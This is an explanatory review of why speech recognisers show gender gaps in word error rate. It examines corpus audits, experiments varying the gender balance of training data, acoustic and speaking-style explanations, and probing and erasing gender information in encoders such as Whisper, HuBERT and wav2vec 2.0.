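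Other recent audits suggest that gender matters less than some other traits. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three that they had trained themselves, on Dutch and Flemish. For most systems, limited proficiency in the language and severe speech impairment produced larger disparities than age, gender or region. The speech impairment result comes from one speaker, a 35-year-old man, so the proficiency result is more informative. They also found that companies' updates to their recognisers did not always reduce the disparities, so an audit of one version may not hold for the next. They cite a 2025 test in which the commercial recogniser Rev AI did worse for men than for women in Newcastle English.

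*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) covers recognisers that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. Women and men had similar error rates in three corpora, and neither group was consistently worse across recognisers or measures. One of the three is CORAAL, the interview collection from which Koenecke and colleagues took their Black speakers, among whom they found an 11-point gap between men and women in 2020. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a recogniser of sounds doesn't have to decide which words the sounds form. But they suggest that the 2020 gap was not an unavoidable result of how these men's voices sound.

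### Why Fair-Speech shows such a large gap

The gap against men on Fair-Speech is far larger than in most other studies, and it could reflect either men's voices or the make-up of the corpus. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* attributes it to voices. According to the paper, everyone in Fair-Speech read the same sentences, so differences in wording could not hide an effect of voice, as they might on Common Voice.

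But Veliche and colleagues had speakers word their own commands, because people pause differently when they read and may mispronounce unfamiliar names. Women and men do read the same sentences in FLEURS, so if identical wording revealed a large disadvantage for male voices, it should appear there too. Neither Attanasio and colleagues nor *AHELM* found a general gap of that kind.

Veliche and colleagues offered a different explanation, that men tend to speak in a less standard way than women. All four recognisers they tested made more errors for men. Whisper large-v2, for example, had a WER of 3.9% for women and 7.9% for men. For one of Meta's recognisers, they used regression to estimate that men's WER was 1.39 times women's (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.53), while the raw ratio was 1.51. However, as they describe it, the regression compares one trait at a time, so the estimate for gender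 isn't adjusted for ethnicity.

Men supplied far more of the Black speakers' recordings, and women supplied more of the Asian speakers'. Whisper large-v2's word error rate was 9.5% for Black speakers and between 3.7% and 5.1% for every other ethnic group, so ethnicity could account for some of the difference between men's and women's error rates.

Herron and colleagues found two other results that look like side effects of imbalance. People aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than both younger and older adults, although voices change little in middle age. Native English speakers had a higher WER than non-native speakers (6.1% versus 3.8% with Whisper large-v2), contrary to most other research.

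### The checks

Herron and colleagues therefore re-analysed all 593 speakers in May 2026, using three recognisers with different training: Whisper medium, wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on Common Voice. Before any adjustment, they found the same large gap against men. They then made these checks:

1. **Outliers.** Some speakers had an average WER above 100%. The researchers removed speakers, and individual recordings, more than three standard deviations from the mean.
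2. **Noise.** They measured each recording's signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background, and dropped recordings below 10 decibels, where the speech has less than ten times the power of the noise. Most recordings passed.
3. **Text complexity.** They counted the share of each speaker's words that were missing from a standard English dictionary. It varied little between groups, and the groups with the most errors were not always the ones who used the most unusual words.
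4. **Number of speakers.** By their formula, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group if the standard deviation among speakers is 15 points.
5. **Combined groups.** They compared women and men matched on the other recorded traits, and tested whether the differences averaged out to zero over all the combinations.

The text check is crude because a command can be hard to recognise even if it contains no unusual words. "Play Hurt by Cash" contains only dictionary words, but a recogniser has to identify "Hurt" as a song and "Cash" as a singer. Differences in what women and men asked for could therefore still contribute to the gap.

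After the last step, the differences by gender, age and socioeconomic background were no longer significant. With everything else held constant, however, Black speakers were still recognised worse than average and white speakers better. When the researchers grouped people only by first language and ethnicity, all three recognisers did worse for Black native English speakers than for any other group. This explains the oddly high error rate among native speakers, which was confined to those who were Black.

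Herron and colleagues cite a similar case in a corpus from the smart speaker maker Sonos, where some differences by age and gender disappeared once researchers controlled for other traits.

### What remains of the gap

The published figures don't support attributing the gender gap on Fair-Speech to race alone. Suppose WER depended only on ethnicity, and two-thirds of the recordings by Black speakers came from men. Black speakers would then account for about 43% of men's recordings and 18% of women's. With Whisper large-v2, whose WER is about 5.5 points higher for Black speakers than for everyone else, that difference would produce a gender gap of 1.4 points. The actual gap is 4 points. Even if every Black speaker in the corpus were a man, ethnicity alone would produce a gap of only about 3.6 points.

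Something else must therefore add to the gap. Two possible causes are a gender gap specific to Black speakers, like the one Koenecke and colleagues found in their interviews, and a small number of men with extremely high error rates. With 272 men in the corpus, each man whose WER is 100% instead of 5% raises the average for men by about 0.35 points, so a dozen such men would produce a 4-point gap. Removing outliers would eliminate most of this effect, which may partly explain why the gap disappeared in the re-analysis.

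The test on combined groups can't rule out the first candidate, because it appears to give every combination of traits the same weight regardless of how many people have it. Opposite gaps in small groups could then offset a large gap among Black speakers, who make up 30% of the corpus.

Many of these combinations must also contain very few people. Crossing gender with the four age groups, seven ethnic groups, three income levels and two language groups in the published breakdown gives 336 combinations, with fewer than two speakers each on average. Herron and colleagues merged the rarer first languages to reduce the problem, and they warn against reading too much into the worst-recognised combination. For Whisper, this was a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians as a whole had far fewer errors than Black speakers.

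So their finding that gender has no broad effect on this corpus is plausible but not established. A more direct test would compare women and men within each of the larger ethnic groups, average over speakers, and report the result with and without the outliers. If the gap were confined to Black speakers, dialect would be a more likely cause than the pitch or resonance of men's voices, and training a recogniser to ignore pitch and resonance would do little to close the gap.

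The size of the gap is also uncertain even before any adjustment, because the two sets of Whisper results differ. For Whisper small on Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues report WERs of 5.2% for women and 13.3% for men, a ratio of 2.6. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports 8.5% and 15.3%, a ratio of 1.8. Differences in how the researchers standardised the text or ran the decoder could explain the discrepancy. If the ratio changed by less than this after a new training method was introduced, it would be hard to tell whether the method or the testing procedure was responsible, unless the same researchers tested the recogniser in the same way before and after.

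## Why error rates differ: training data, voices and speaking style

The most common explanation for gender gaps is that recognisers learn mostly from men's speech. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, call the shortage of women's speech in training data the key factor behind women's higher error rates. This shortage could explain the gaps against women, but not why many recognisers make more errors for men. Other possible explanations are that higher voices are harder to decode, or that women and men differ in how fluently they talk and what they say.

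### How much of the training speech comes from women

If women's share of the training data determined the gap in error rates, a recogniser trained mostly on men's speech would make more errors on women's speech. Replacing men's recordings with women's would shrink the gap and eventually reverse it.

The first part of this prediction held in French broadcasts. For *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of radio and television. Women made up a third of the speakers but supplied only 23% of the speech. When the recogniser was tested on another 70 hours, the average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

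But the gap appeared only for some speakers and some kinds of speech. Among people who spoke often and at length on a show (roughly, the presenters), median WER was 21% for both genders, even though women supplied only 21% of presenters' speech in the training data. Among those who spoke rarely, such as guests, average WER was 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men. Prepared speech, such as news reports, showed no significant gap at the researchers' strict threshold, and women's median WER was slightly lower than men's. In debates and entertainment shows, average WER was 61.3% for women and 46.5% for men.

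Garnerin and colleagues suggest that an adaptation step produced this pattern. Their recogniser adjusts to each speaker, and it has more speech from presenters to adjust to. If women's voices match the mostly male training data less well, the adjustment could compensate for presenters but not for guests. Running the recogniser without the adjustment would test this, but they leave that to future work. The direction of the gap also varied from show to show, so something other than gender may have made certain women's speech hard to recognise.

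That study used a single training set, so it can't show what a different share would do. In their later LibriSpeech study, Garnerin and colleagues varied the share directly, training the same type of recogniser from scratch each time. The three mixed training sets contained 3,816 audiobook recordings each, and the two single-gender sets 2,671. WERs on the clean test set, in per cent, were:

| Women's share of training recordings | Women | Men | Women minus men |
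|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7 | 9.1 | +5.6 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 8.3 | +2.6 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 9.1 | +1.9 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 8.3 | +1.3 |
| 100% | 10.9 | 12.7 | −1.8 |

The gap narrows with each increase in women's share of the training speech and reverses when all of it is by women, which fits the explanation. The changes are small between 30% and 70%. Men's WER was the same at those two shares, although the number of men's recordings fell from 2,671 to 1,145. Women's recordings also seem to improve recognition of men's speech. Training on 2,671 recordings by men gave men a WER of 9.1%, while training on the same number by men plus 1,145 by women gave them 8.3%.

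Chance could produce differences of that size. Garnerin and colleagues also drew two more balanced training sets, which differed only in their randomly chosen recordings. One gave an overall WER of 9.3% and the other 7.7%, a difference about as large as the usual gap between women and men in these experiments. Restarting the training with different random settings made no significant difference. Which people are in the training set therefore seems to matter about as much as their gender, at least on a test set of 40 speakers. Only the gap after men-only training in the table is much too large to be explained by the random choice of recordings.

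### Fine-tuning on men alone

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, asked the same question about a pretrained recogniser. They fine-tuned Whisper small on 11 sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech chapters, raising the share read by women from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They then tested each version on LibriSpeech's harder test set, with 17 women and 16 men. The WERs are again in per cent:

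| Women's share of fine-tuning chapters | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69 | 9.07 | +2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48 | 8.42 | +0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15 | 9.62 | −1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02 | 8.48 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20 | 9.99 | −0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11 | 8.33 | +0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.94 | −0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07 | 9.16 | −0.09 |
| 70% | 7.49 | 7.68 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 9.59 | 10.23 | −0.64 |
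| 90% | 9.33 | 10.59 | −1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62 | 9.51 | −1.89 |

Fine-tuning on men alone nearly closed the gap, cutting women's WER by 3.2 points and men's by less than one. A lack of women in the fine-tuning data therefore can't have been what put women at a disadvantage on this test set. Whisper may have been poorly adapted to audiobooks, and the women's recordings happened to suffer more from this. Part of the improvement could even come from formatting, since fine-tuning also teaches the model how words are written in LibriSpeech's transcripts.

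Women's WER also does not fall as their share rises. A straight line fitted to the 11 results for women is almost flat. The line for men rises by about one point from end to end, but results for neighbouring mixes often differ by more.

The best overall WER, 7.58%, came at 70% women, and ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that a share of 60 to 70% offers the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This reads too much into one result, because at 80% the WER was more than two points higher for both genders, and such a small change in the share of women seems unlikely to have caused that large an increase. The 70% set probably just had a favorable selection of chapters, since two balanced sets also differed substantially in the earlier LibriSpeech study.

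Whisper's original training data surely included many women, so the men-only result also doesn't show that recognisers can be trained well without women's speech. When Garnerin and colleagues trained from scratch on men's speech alone, women's WER was more than five points higher than men's.

In 2022, researchers pretrained versions of wav2vec 2.0 on women's speech, men's speech or a balanced mix. When they fine-tuned the whole model, single-gender pretraining led to worse recognition overall. When they used the encoder only to supply embeddings to another system, the balanced version was not always the best. The relative gap between women and men changed little with the pretraining mix.

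A recogniser needs a fair amount of women's speech at some stage of its training, and it performs much worse without any. Beyond that amount, the share of women's speech seems to matter less than which speakers and recordings are included.

### One recogniser, opposite gaps

The share of women in the training data does not alone determine the gap, because the same recogniser can make more errors on women in one test and more on men in another. Fucci and colleagues trained a recogniser on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of them by men, and tested it on two further sets of talks. On the smaller set, with 12 talks, the WER was 8.7% for women and 6.6% for men. On the larger, with 27 talks, it was 8.5% for women and 10.8% for men.

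They suspect that accents are the cause. Ten of the 12 speakers in the smaller set were American, compared with only a third in the larger set. Among the larger set's non-American speakers, accents differed by gender. Three of the five women were native English speakers from Canada or Australia, while the men's accents ranged from Northern Europe to Kenya. With so few speakers, a few unfamiliar accents can outweigh any effect of gender.

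Air traffic control provides a more extreme case. Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain Shifted ASR?*, fine-tuned one version of wav2vec 2.0 on women's speech from simulated control sessions and another on an equal amount of men's, then tested each on speakers of the same gender. With one hour of fine-tuning speech per version, the WER was 17.6% for women and 36.7% for men. With 3.5 hours, it was 12.4% for women and 28.7% for men.

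Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may have some gender bias, but they call for more thorough experiments before drawing firm conclusions. The corpus has only ten speakers, none of them native speakers of English, and no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Each WER is therefore based on very few people, and one or two strong accents among the men could account for most of the difference.

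### Are higher voices harder to recognise?

There is an acoustic reason to expect more errors for higher voices. When the vocal folds vibrate 120 times a second, they produce harmonics, which are sounds at 120 Hz and its multiples (240, 360, 480 Hz and so on). The vocal tract strengthens the harmonics near its resonances, called formants, so a recogniser can locate a formant only from the harmonics around it.

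Harmonics are farther apart in higher-pitched voices. If a vowel has a formant at 500 Hz, a voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has a harmonic close to the peak, at 480 Hz, while the nearest harmonics in a voice at 200 Hz are at 400 and 600 Hz. Up to 3,000 Hz, the lower voice has 25 harmonics and the higher one has only 15, so the higher voice shows the vowel's spectrum in less detail.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Pitch changes constantly in natural speech, which moves the harmonics across the formants and fills in some of the missing detail. Consonants such as "s" and "f" are mostly noise, so harmonic spacing has little bearing on them. If the effect were large, women would have higher WERs than men in most languages and corpora, but they do not. A large effect should also shift the gap against women in languages where their pitch is furthest above men's.

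Attanasio and colleagues tested this second prediction along with two others, about loudness and speaking rate. For each language, they compared the difference between women's and men's averages on each feature with the relative gap in WER. Three acoustic features, three corpora and two recognisers gave 18 correlations. Four were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about one.

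The four show no consistent effect. The strongest correlation was −0.83, between pitch and the gap, for SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli. If the researchers subtracted men's pitch from women's, as they did with the error rates, women did relatively better where their voices were higher compared with men's, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the spacing of harmonics. Whisper showed a weaker correlation in the same direction on FLEURS (−0.53), but on Common Voice the correlations for both recognisers were positive and not significant. The correlation between speaking rate and the gap was just as inconsistent. For SeamlessM4T, it was +0.62 on FLEURS and −0.51 on Common Voice.

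Loudness was not significant in any of the six combinations of corpus and recogniser. Attanasio and colleagues quote a voice-technology expert who proposed that women drivers could learn to speak louder and towards the microphone, but the paper's results give no reason to expect that such lessons would close the gap.

They also used the acoustic features together in regressions to predict the gap in each language, but the features did little better than chance. The regressions accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in the gap (*R*² = 0.24). With only 19 languages, or 11 for VoxPopuli, even three columns of random numbers would give an average *R*² of about 0.2.

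A second set of regressions predicted the error rate of individual recordings, and here the average *R*² was only 0.03. This is weaker evidence against an acoustic cause than it seems, because error rates vary widely between recordings for reasons unrelated to gender. If women's average WER were 2 points above men's, and recordings within each gender had a standard deviation of 20 points, gender would explain only about 0.25% of the variation between recordings. A feature that explained 3% could therefore in principle account for the whole gap. A more direct test would check whether the gap between women and men shrinks when pitch is added to the regression.

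Average pitch may also be the wrong thing to measure. A recogniser could do well on high voices in general and fail on any pitch that was rare in its training data, high or low. Fucci and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added artificially altered voices to the training data. Recognition improved most in the pitch ranges that had been rarest. ElGhazaly and colleagues compared the spread of pitches in their training sets with that in the test set, and likewise argue that a wide spread in the training data helps. Their results don't fit this neatly, because the training set without women had the fewest high voices, yet women's WER was no worse with it than with the balanced set.

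### Speaking style and content

When researchers cite speaking style, they are usually explaining why error rates are higher for men. Adda-Decker and Lamel found lower WERs for women and looked for causes in pronunciation, vocabulary and idiom. According to Garnerin and colleagues' summary, they suggested that more of the men in the broadcasts were not professional speakers, and that women may keep closer to standard pronunciation. Men in some corpora also produce more disfluencies (hesitations, repetitions and false starts).

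These habits plausibly cause errors. A false start leaves a word fragment that the recogniser may turn into a different word, and a casual pronunciation can drop the sounds that tell two words apart. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, studied such factors word by word in the output of two recognisers on conversational speech. They note that earlier work had linked errors to rare words, short words, and very loud or fast speech, but that the huge differences in error rates between speakers remained largely unexplained.

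The French broadcasts and air traffic recordings are evidence against men's speaking style as the main cause. If style were the main cause, men should do worst relative to women when people talk freely, and the difference should shrink when they read aloud or follow a script. In the French broadcasts, the gap was not significant in prepared speech, and women's error rate was 15 points higher than men's in spontaneous speech. In the air traffic recordings, men's WER was about twice women's, even though controllers must use a prescribed grammar and vocabulary that leaves little room for informality. The women also spoke faster, at 3.4 words a second compared with 2.9 for men, so slower speech can't explain their lower error rate.

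Speaking style may still matter in particular corpora, as Veliche and colleagues suggested for Fair-Speech. But nobody has yet measured disfluencies and pronunciations in that corpus and shown that the gender gap disappears among speakers who are similar in both.

Content is easier to measure because researchers can count words in the reference transcripts. Attanasio and colleagues counted parts of speech and names of people, places and organisations in each recording. They also computed lexical density, which they defined as the ratio of content words, such as nouns and verbs, to function words, such as pronouns and articles. Women's and men's recordings differed on these measures in some languages, even in corpora of read sentences, so reading aloud does not guarantee that women and men say similar things.

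The differences did not explain the gaps. None of the measures correlated significantly with the gap across languages, and regressions that used them to predict error rates had an average *R*² of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.35. These regressions have the same weakness as the acoustic ones for individual recordings. The counts are also too coarse to distinguish a famous city from an obscure village, though the city's name is far more likely to have appeared in a recogniser's training data. And since the counts come from transcripts, they don't capture how clearly speakers pronounced the words.

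ElGhazaly and colleagues checked whether the content of the training chapters could explain why some of their fine-tuned versions of Whisper did much better than others. They scored each chapter's reading difficulty and measured how similar its text was in meaning to the test chapters. Both measures were about the same in every training set, so neither can explain the differences.

### Missing or unused information

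All these explanations draw on two ways a gap in error rates can arise. The recording may lack information, for example because noise drowned out a consonant or the speaker ran two words together so that nobody could separate them by sound alone. Or the recording may contain the information, but the recogniser fails to use it because its training did not prepare it for that voice, accent or way of talking.

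Widely spaced harmonics would leave information out of the recording, while a shortage of women in the training data would make the recogniser fail to use information that is there. Disfluent speech can involve both problems. Retraining can teach a recogniser to use what is in the recording, but it can't restore what is missing. At most, the recogniser can learn to guess the missing words from context.

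One way to tell the two apart is to change the recogniser but keep the same recordings. Fine-tuning Whisper on men alone cut women's WER from 11.69% to 8.48% and left almost no gender gap. Most of the original gap on that test set was therefore not due to information missing from women's speech. Similarly, the gap against men on Fair-Speech was much smaller in absolute terms with the larger Qwen3-ASR model than with wav2vec 2.0. That comparison is less conclusive, because a recogniser with a language model as its decoder can guess words that are unclear in the audio.

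Another approach is to examine the embeddings before a decoder converts them to text. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, distinguish two ways in which embeddings can cause errors for a group. In systematic error, the encoder places a phoneme (a distinct speech sound, such as the "t" in "train") in a different region for that group than for others. A classifier trained on the other groups will then tend to misclassify the phoneme, but one trained on the group itself should do well. In random error, the embeddings of each phoneme scatter so widely that they overlap with those of other phonemes. Training on the group's own speech then helps little, because the overlap remains.

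To tell these apart, Herron and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify phonemes from the embeddings of six encoders, using clean recordings of voice commands collected by Sonos. They trained some classifiers on women's speech only, some on men's only, and some on equal numbers of women and men, always with the same total number of speakers. They repeated this for children and adults, and for groups with different accents or ethnicities.

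Children's speech is a clear example of random error. Classifiers trained on balanced data identified adults' phonemes better than children's by about 3 to 4%, and training only on children's speech did not improve the results for children. The embeddings of children's speech were also more scattered than those of adults' speech. These results don't prove that the children's recordings lacked the information needed to identify phonemes, since an encoder trained mostly on adult speech could have lost it.

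With balanced training, the gap in phoneme accuracy between women and men was below 1% for all six encoders, and their embeddings were about equally scattered. Training on a single gender slightly improved results for that gender, mainly in the encoders' early layers, and worsened them for the other. Women's and men's phonemes therefore occupy slightly different regions of the embedding space, but on recordings this clean, the difference leaves almost no gender gap to close.

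## Whether gender stored in an encoder causes the errors

Training an encoder to represent women's and men's speech alike makes sense only if the difference in representation causes errors. For that to happen, the speaker's gender has to be readable from the embeddings, the recogniser has to use it when producing text, and this use has to lead to more errors for one gender. Researchers have confirmed that gender is readable from the most widely used encoders. The evidence that recognisers use it is mixed, and very few experiments have tested whether this harms anyone.

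### Why encoders keep the speaker's gender

HuBERT's pretraining encourages the encoder to represent the speaker's voice. The encoder is trained to predict groups based on sound, and the same vowel can fall into one group when a man says it and another when a woman does. An encoder that infers the kind of voice from the surrounding speech will therefore predict the right group more often.

HuBERT's training task seems to reward encoding speaker information only modestly. Yadav, Sitaram and Shah (2023), in *Analysing the Masked predictive coding training criterion*, trained one HuBERT model with the prediction task at its last layer only, and another with the task at three layers. The second model made fewer phoneme errors (4.25% compared with 5.07%), but a classifier using its embeddings identified the speaker correctly less often (78.8% compared with 84.6%). The layers that mattered most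 for identifying the speaker were also lower in the second model, away from the prediction task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that HuBERT learns about speakers as an indirect by-product of the task.

Pretraining rewards wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper even less for encoding the speaker's voice, but it doesn't penalize them for doing so. For example, Whisper's encoder can retain gender information without raising the training loss, as long as the decoder can still identify the words. This information may even help the model interpret formants.

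Fine-tuning for transcription removes some of this information, even when no training objective targets it. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, tested wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, an encoder trained much like HuBERT, before and after fine-tuning. Gender and age became considerably harder to read from the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native language stayed about as readable as before. The researchers suggest that a recogniser benefits from keeping accent and dialect because these affect which sounds stand for which words, whereas gender and age mostly affect how the voice sounds.

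### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a property can be read from embeddings. For gender, the usual procedure is this:

1. Run recordings with known gender labels through the encoder, without changing the encoder, and save the embeddings from one layer.
2. Average each recording's embeddings over time, which gives one list of numbers, *h*, per recording.
3. Train a linear classifier on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (*w* · *h* + *b*), and answers "woman" if the total is positive and "man" if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the answers fit the labels.
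4. Test the classifier on recordings of people who were not in the training set.

The last step matters because a probe can memorise individual speakers. In a corpus of more than 1,000 speakers, Herron and colleagues found that their first probes learned which group each training speaker belonged to and did much worse on new people. They solved this by compressing each embedding into five numbers and training the compression to remove information that identifies the speaker.

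Researchers usually score probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for women and men. The F1 score for women combines the proportion of recordings the probe labels "woman" that are by women with the proportion of women's recordings that it labels correctly. A perfect probe has a macro-F1 of 1, and guessing between two groups of equal size gives about 0.5.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, probed every layer of Whisper medium and of large HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 English clips from Common Voice and tested them on up to 1,500 clips from other speakers. The table gives the probe score at the best layer and the absolute WER gap between two groups that differ in the probed trait.

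| | Whisper | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, macro-F1 (chance 0.50) | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.924 |
| Accent, macro-F1 (chance 0.19) | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.544 |
| Age, macro-F1 (chance 0.20) | 0.397 | 0.375 | 0.354 |
| WER gap, men and women | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| WER gap, Indian or South Asian and English accents | 3.2 points | 9.3 points | 16.4 points |
| WER gap, teenagers and people in their forties | 6.4 points | 9.9 points | 14.9 points |

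Of gender, accent and age, gender is by far the easiest to predict from the encoder, yet it has the smallest WER gap in every model. The comparison is rough because the gender probe chooses between two classes and the other probes among five, and because the researchers picked accent and age groups with a clear difference in WER. Still, a high probe score for a trait is evidently a poor sign of a large WER gap.

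A probe can show that a simple formula recovers gender from the embeddings, but not whether the recogniser uses that information to transcribe speech. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and adds that an experiment to test whether a model uses a property has to remove all of that property and nothing else.

### Readable gender and the size of the gap

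If recognisers used gender in a harmful way, one might expect larger error gaps between genders in languages where gender is easier to read from the encoder. Attanasio and colleagues checked this across the 19 languages of their Common Voice test. They trained one probe for each position in the last layer of Whisper's encoder to predict the speaker's gender, then averaged the F1 scores over the positions that contained speech. Control probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

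Across languages, the correlation between the probe score and the relative gap was −0.65. The gap is positive when women's WER is higher than men's and negative when it is lower, so women tended to do better relative to men in languages where the probe could detect gender more easily. The results in those languages were not necessarily more equal, because the gap can fall below zero. For example, if men's WER stays at 10% while women's falls from 10% to 8%, the gap goes from zero to −20%.

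Attanasio and colleagues suggest that making gender harder to read from the encoder could help reduce disparities, but their correlation doesn't support this. If the correlation were causal, hiding gender would raise women's error rates relative to men's. This would narrow the gap only in languages where men have more errors. In languages where women have more, it would widen the gap, and making gender easier to read would be the better policy.

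There are good reasons to doubt that the correlation is causal. With 19 languages, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.28 to −0.85, so some association probably exists in these data, but other factors could produce it. Suppose the women in one language recorded with poor microphones. Noise would obscure both their words and the cues to their gender, so the language would show a low probe score and a high WER for women. This would match the observed pattern even if the recogniser made no use of gender.

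The samples are also very uneven. The English recordings come from 476 women, but the Serbian come from 11, the Slovak from 13 and the Finnish from 17. With so few voices, both the probe score and the gap depend heavily on who took part. The probe score had almost no correlation with men's error rate (0.13) or women's (−0.003), so we can't tell from the result which group's errors change. SeamlessM4T, whose gaps on read sentences often differed from Whisper's, was not probed.

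In speech translation, gender that can be read from the encoder clearly helps women. The words "I was born" don't reveal the speaker's gender, but a French translation needs "né" for a man and "née" for a woman. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) probed three systems that translate English into Spanish, French and Italian, and counted how often each chose the right form for words about the speaker.

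In the system where the probe detected gender best (an average macro-F1 of 0.95), 79% of these words were correct when the speaker was a woman. In SeamlessM4T, where the probe scored 0.54, barely better than chance, only 14% were correct for women, compared with 90% for men. When the voice gave no usable cue, the systems mostly defaulted to masculine forms. Across the nine combinations of system and language, the probe score accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.99), but the nine points form three clusters of three, and the systems differ in many ways besides how they treat gender.

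Fucci and colleagues point out that this contradicts the common belief that removing gender information makes language technology fairer. They also see an ethical problem in relying on someone's voice to decide how to refer to them. The result applies only partly to transcription, because the audio normally contains the word the recogniser has to write. But "né" and "née" sound the same in French, so the correct spelling sometimes depends on the speaker's gender.

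### Erasing gender from the embeddings

A more direct test of whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed this for language models. The simplest way to remove gender is to find the direction in which women's and men's average embeddings differ and delete whatever lies along it. If *μ*<sub>w</sub> and *μ*<sub>m</sub> are the two averages, then

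*d* = (*μ*<sub>w</sub> − *μ*<sub>m</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>w</sub> − *μ*<sub>m</sub>‖ and *h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*) *d*,

where *h*′ is the embedding after erasure. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 5) for women and (1, 5) for men. The averages differ only in the first number, so erasure sets that number to zero. An embedding of (3.4, 4.2) becomes (0, 4.2), and both averages become (0, 5). Once the averages coincide, no linear probe can do better than guessing on those data. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same result with the smallest possible change to the embeddings.

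Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied LEACE to versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that had been fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. They erased gender at every layer in turn, because a later layer can rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. They then measured the WER on LibriSpeech and on TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences in several American dialects:

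| Recogniser | Test corpus | WER before | WER after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | +0.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | +0.9% |
| HuBERT | LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% | +40% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% | +12% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of erasing gender on recognition as minimal. That is fair for wav2vec 2.0 but not for HuBERT, which made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech after the erasure. Both corpora have gender labels, but they don't report separate WERs for women and men, so we can't tell from their experiment whether erasing gender narrows the gap.

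HuBERT's extra errors could mean that it uses gender, that the erased directions carried something else the recogniser needed, or that small distortions built up over 24 layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes two controls that help to separate these explanations. The first is to remove the same number of random directions and check that this does less damage. The second is to give the model the correct labels back and check that its performance recovers.

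Their tests on BERT, a language model, show why the controls matter. Removing information about grammatical relations with an older method cut the model's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 9%, but removing equally many random directions cut it to 5%, so the first drop doesn't show that BERT relies on grammar. With LEACE, the targeted removal cut accuracy to 87%, and adding the correct labels then raised it to 97%. The random removal left accuracy at 94%. Krishnan and colleagues used LEACE, the better method, but report neither control, so the cause of HuBERT's extra errors remains unknown.

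The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser may have used gender even though erasing it had little effect. LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can find. In the early layers, a more flexible classifier could still read gender after the erasure, and the next layer restored it almost completely. Only the last two layers did not restore it. An early layer could therefore have used the speaker's gender to interpret a vowel's formants and then passed on the vowel. In that case, erasing gender at the end would not harm recognition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of ways to examine what happens inside AI models, also warns that imperfect erasure undermines conclusions about cause.

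The experiment does show that wav2vec 2.0's output layer doesn't need gender information. The position of that information helps explain why. When Krishnan and colleagues probed single moments instead of averages, they could read gender in the last four layers of the fine-tuned models almost only from the first and last moments of a recording, which are often silent. *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech* (Feng, Hsu and Lee, 2022) had already found that HuBERT stores speaker information at silent positions.

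Both recognisers use CTC, which treats each embedding separately, so gender stored at a silent moment in the last layer can't change the letters chosen for a word two seconds later. A probe trained on the average of the whole recording can still detect gender. In Whisper, by contrast, the decoder can use every position when it produces a word.

Another possible reason that erasing gender harms recognition so little is that the encoder may store gender and speech sounds in separate directions. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) found that the directions that distinguish speakers are at right angles to those that distinguish speech sounds. Deleting one set therefore leaves the other intact, just as erasing the first number in the example left the second unchanged.

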